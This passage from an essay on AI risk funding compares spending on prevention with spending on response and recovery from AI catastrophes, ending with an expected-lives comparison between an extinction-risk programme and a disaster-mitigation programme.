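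Zhang and colleagues compare prevention to fire-resistant building codes and loss reduction to fire escapes, and they are more interested in prevention. Their preference makes sense for AI systems that companies haven't released yet. But nobody can impose new safeguards on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so response and recovery are the only options for some dangers.

Skilled people are scarce too. A security engineer who spends a year planning shutdowns can't spend that year making AI systems safer. The conflict is sharpest for the few people who understand both advanced AI and critical infrastructure. Gruetzemacher admits that keeping it possible to regain control would take significant resources, and that it is unclear which organisations could manage the work. But most grid engineers, food scientists and public health workers would never have worked on AI alignment.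 If Jackson is right that resilience pays, companies and utilities could also fund some of this work themselves.

Finally, money spent on recovery is useless if nobody survives. The AI experts' median forecasts from 2022 imply that some people would survive three in four AI catastrophes, so the chance of extinction reduces the expected value of recovery plans by only a quarter. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about superintelligence would consider recovery plans nearly worthless against a superintelligent AI, but such plans could still be useful after a pandemic that terrorists started with a weaker AI's help.

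Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend funding all three layers when the budget is large, because the best opportunities in each layer run out. With a small budget, it may be better to fund only one. They give no formula for dividing money between different dangers. Gruetzemacher says that AI safety work has concentrated almost entirely on prevention and alignment. If so, the cheapest remaining improvements may be in response and recovery, even if prevention should keep most of the money.

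A funder might be able to afford only one of two programmes. The first lowers the chance of extinction from AI by 0.01 percentage points. The second, which might fund stored food or emergency plans, reduces deaths in survivable AI catastrophes by 1%. If only people alive today count, the first saves 800,000 lives in expectation. The second saves 720,000, assuming a 9% chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, so the choice is close. If we also count 40 billion future lives that extinction would prevent, the first saves 4.8 million and is much better, unless the second also lowers existential risk by at least 0.0085 percentage points. Nobody has measured the second programme's effect on existential risk that precisely.
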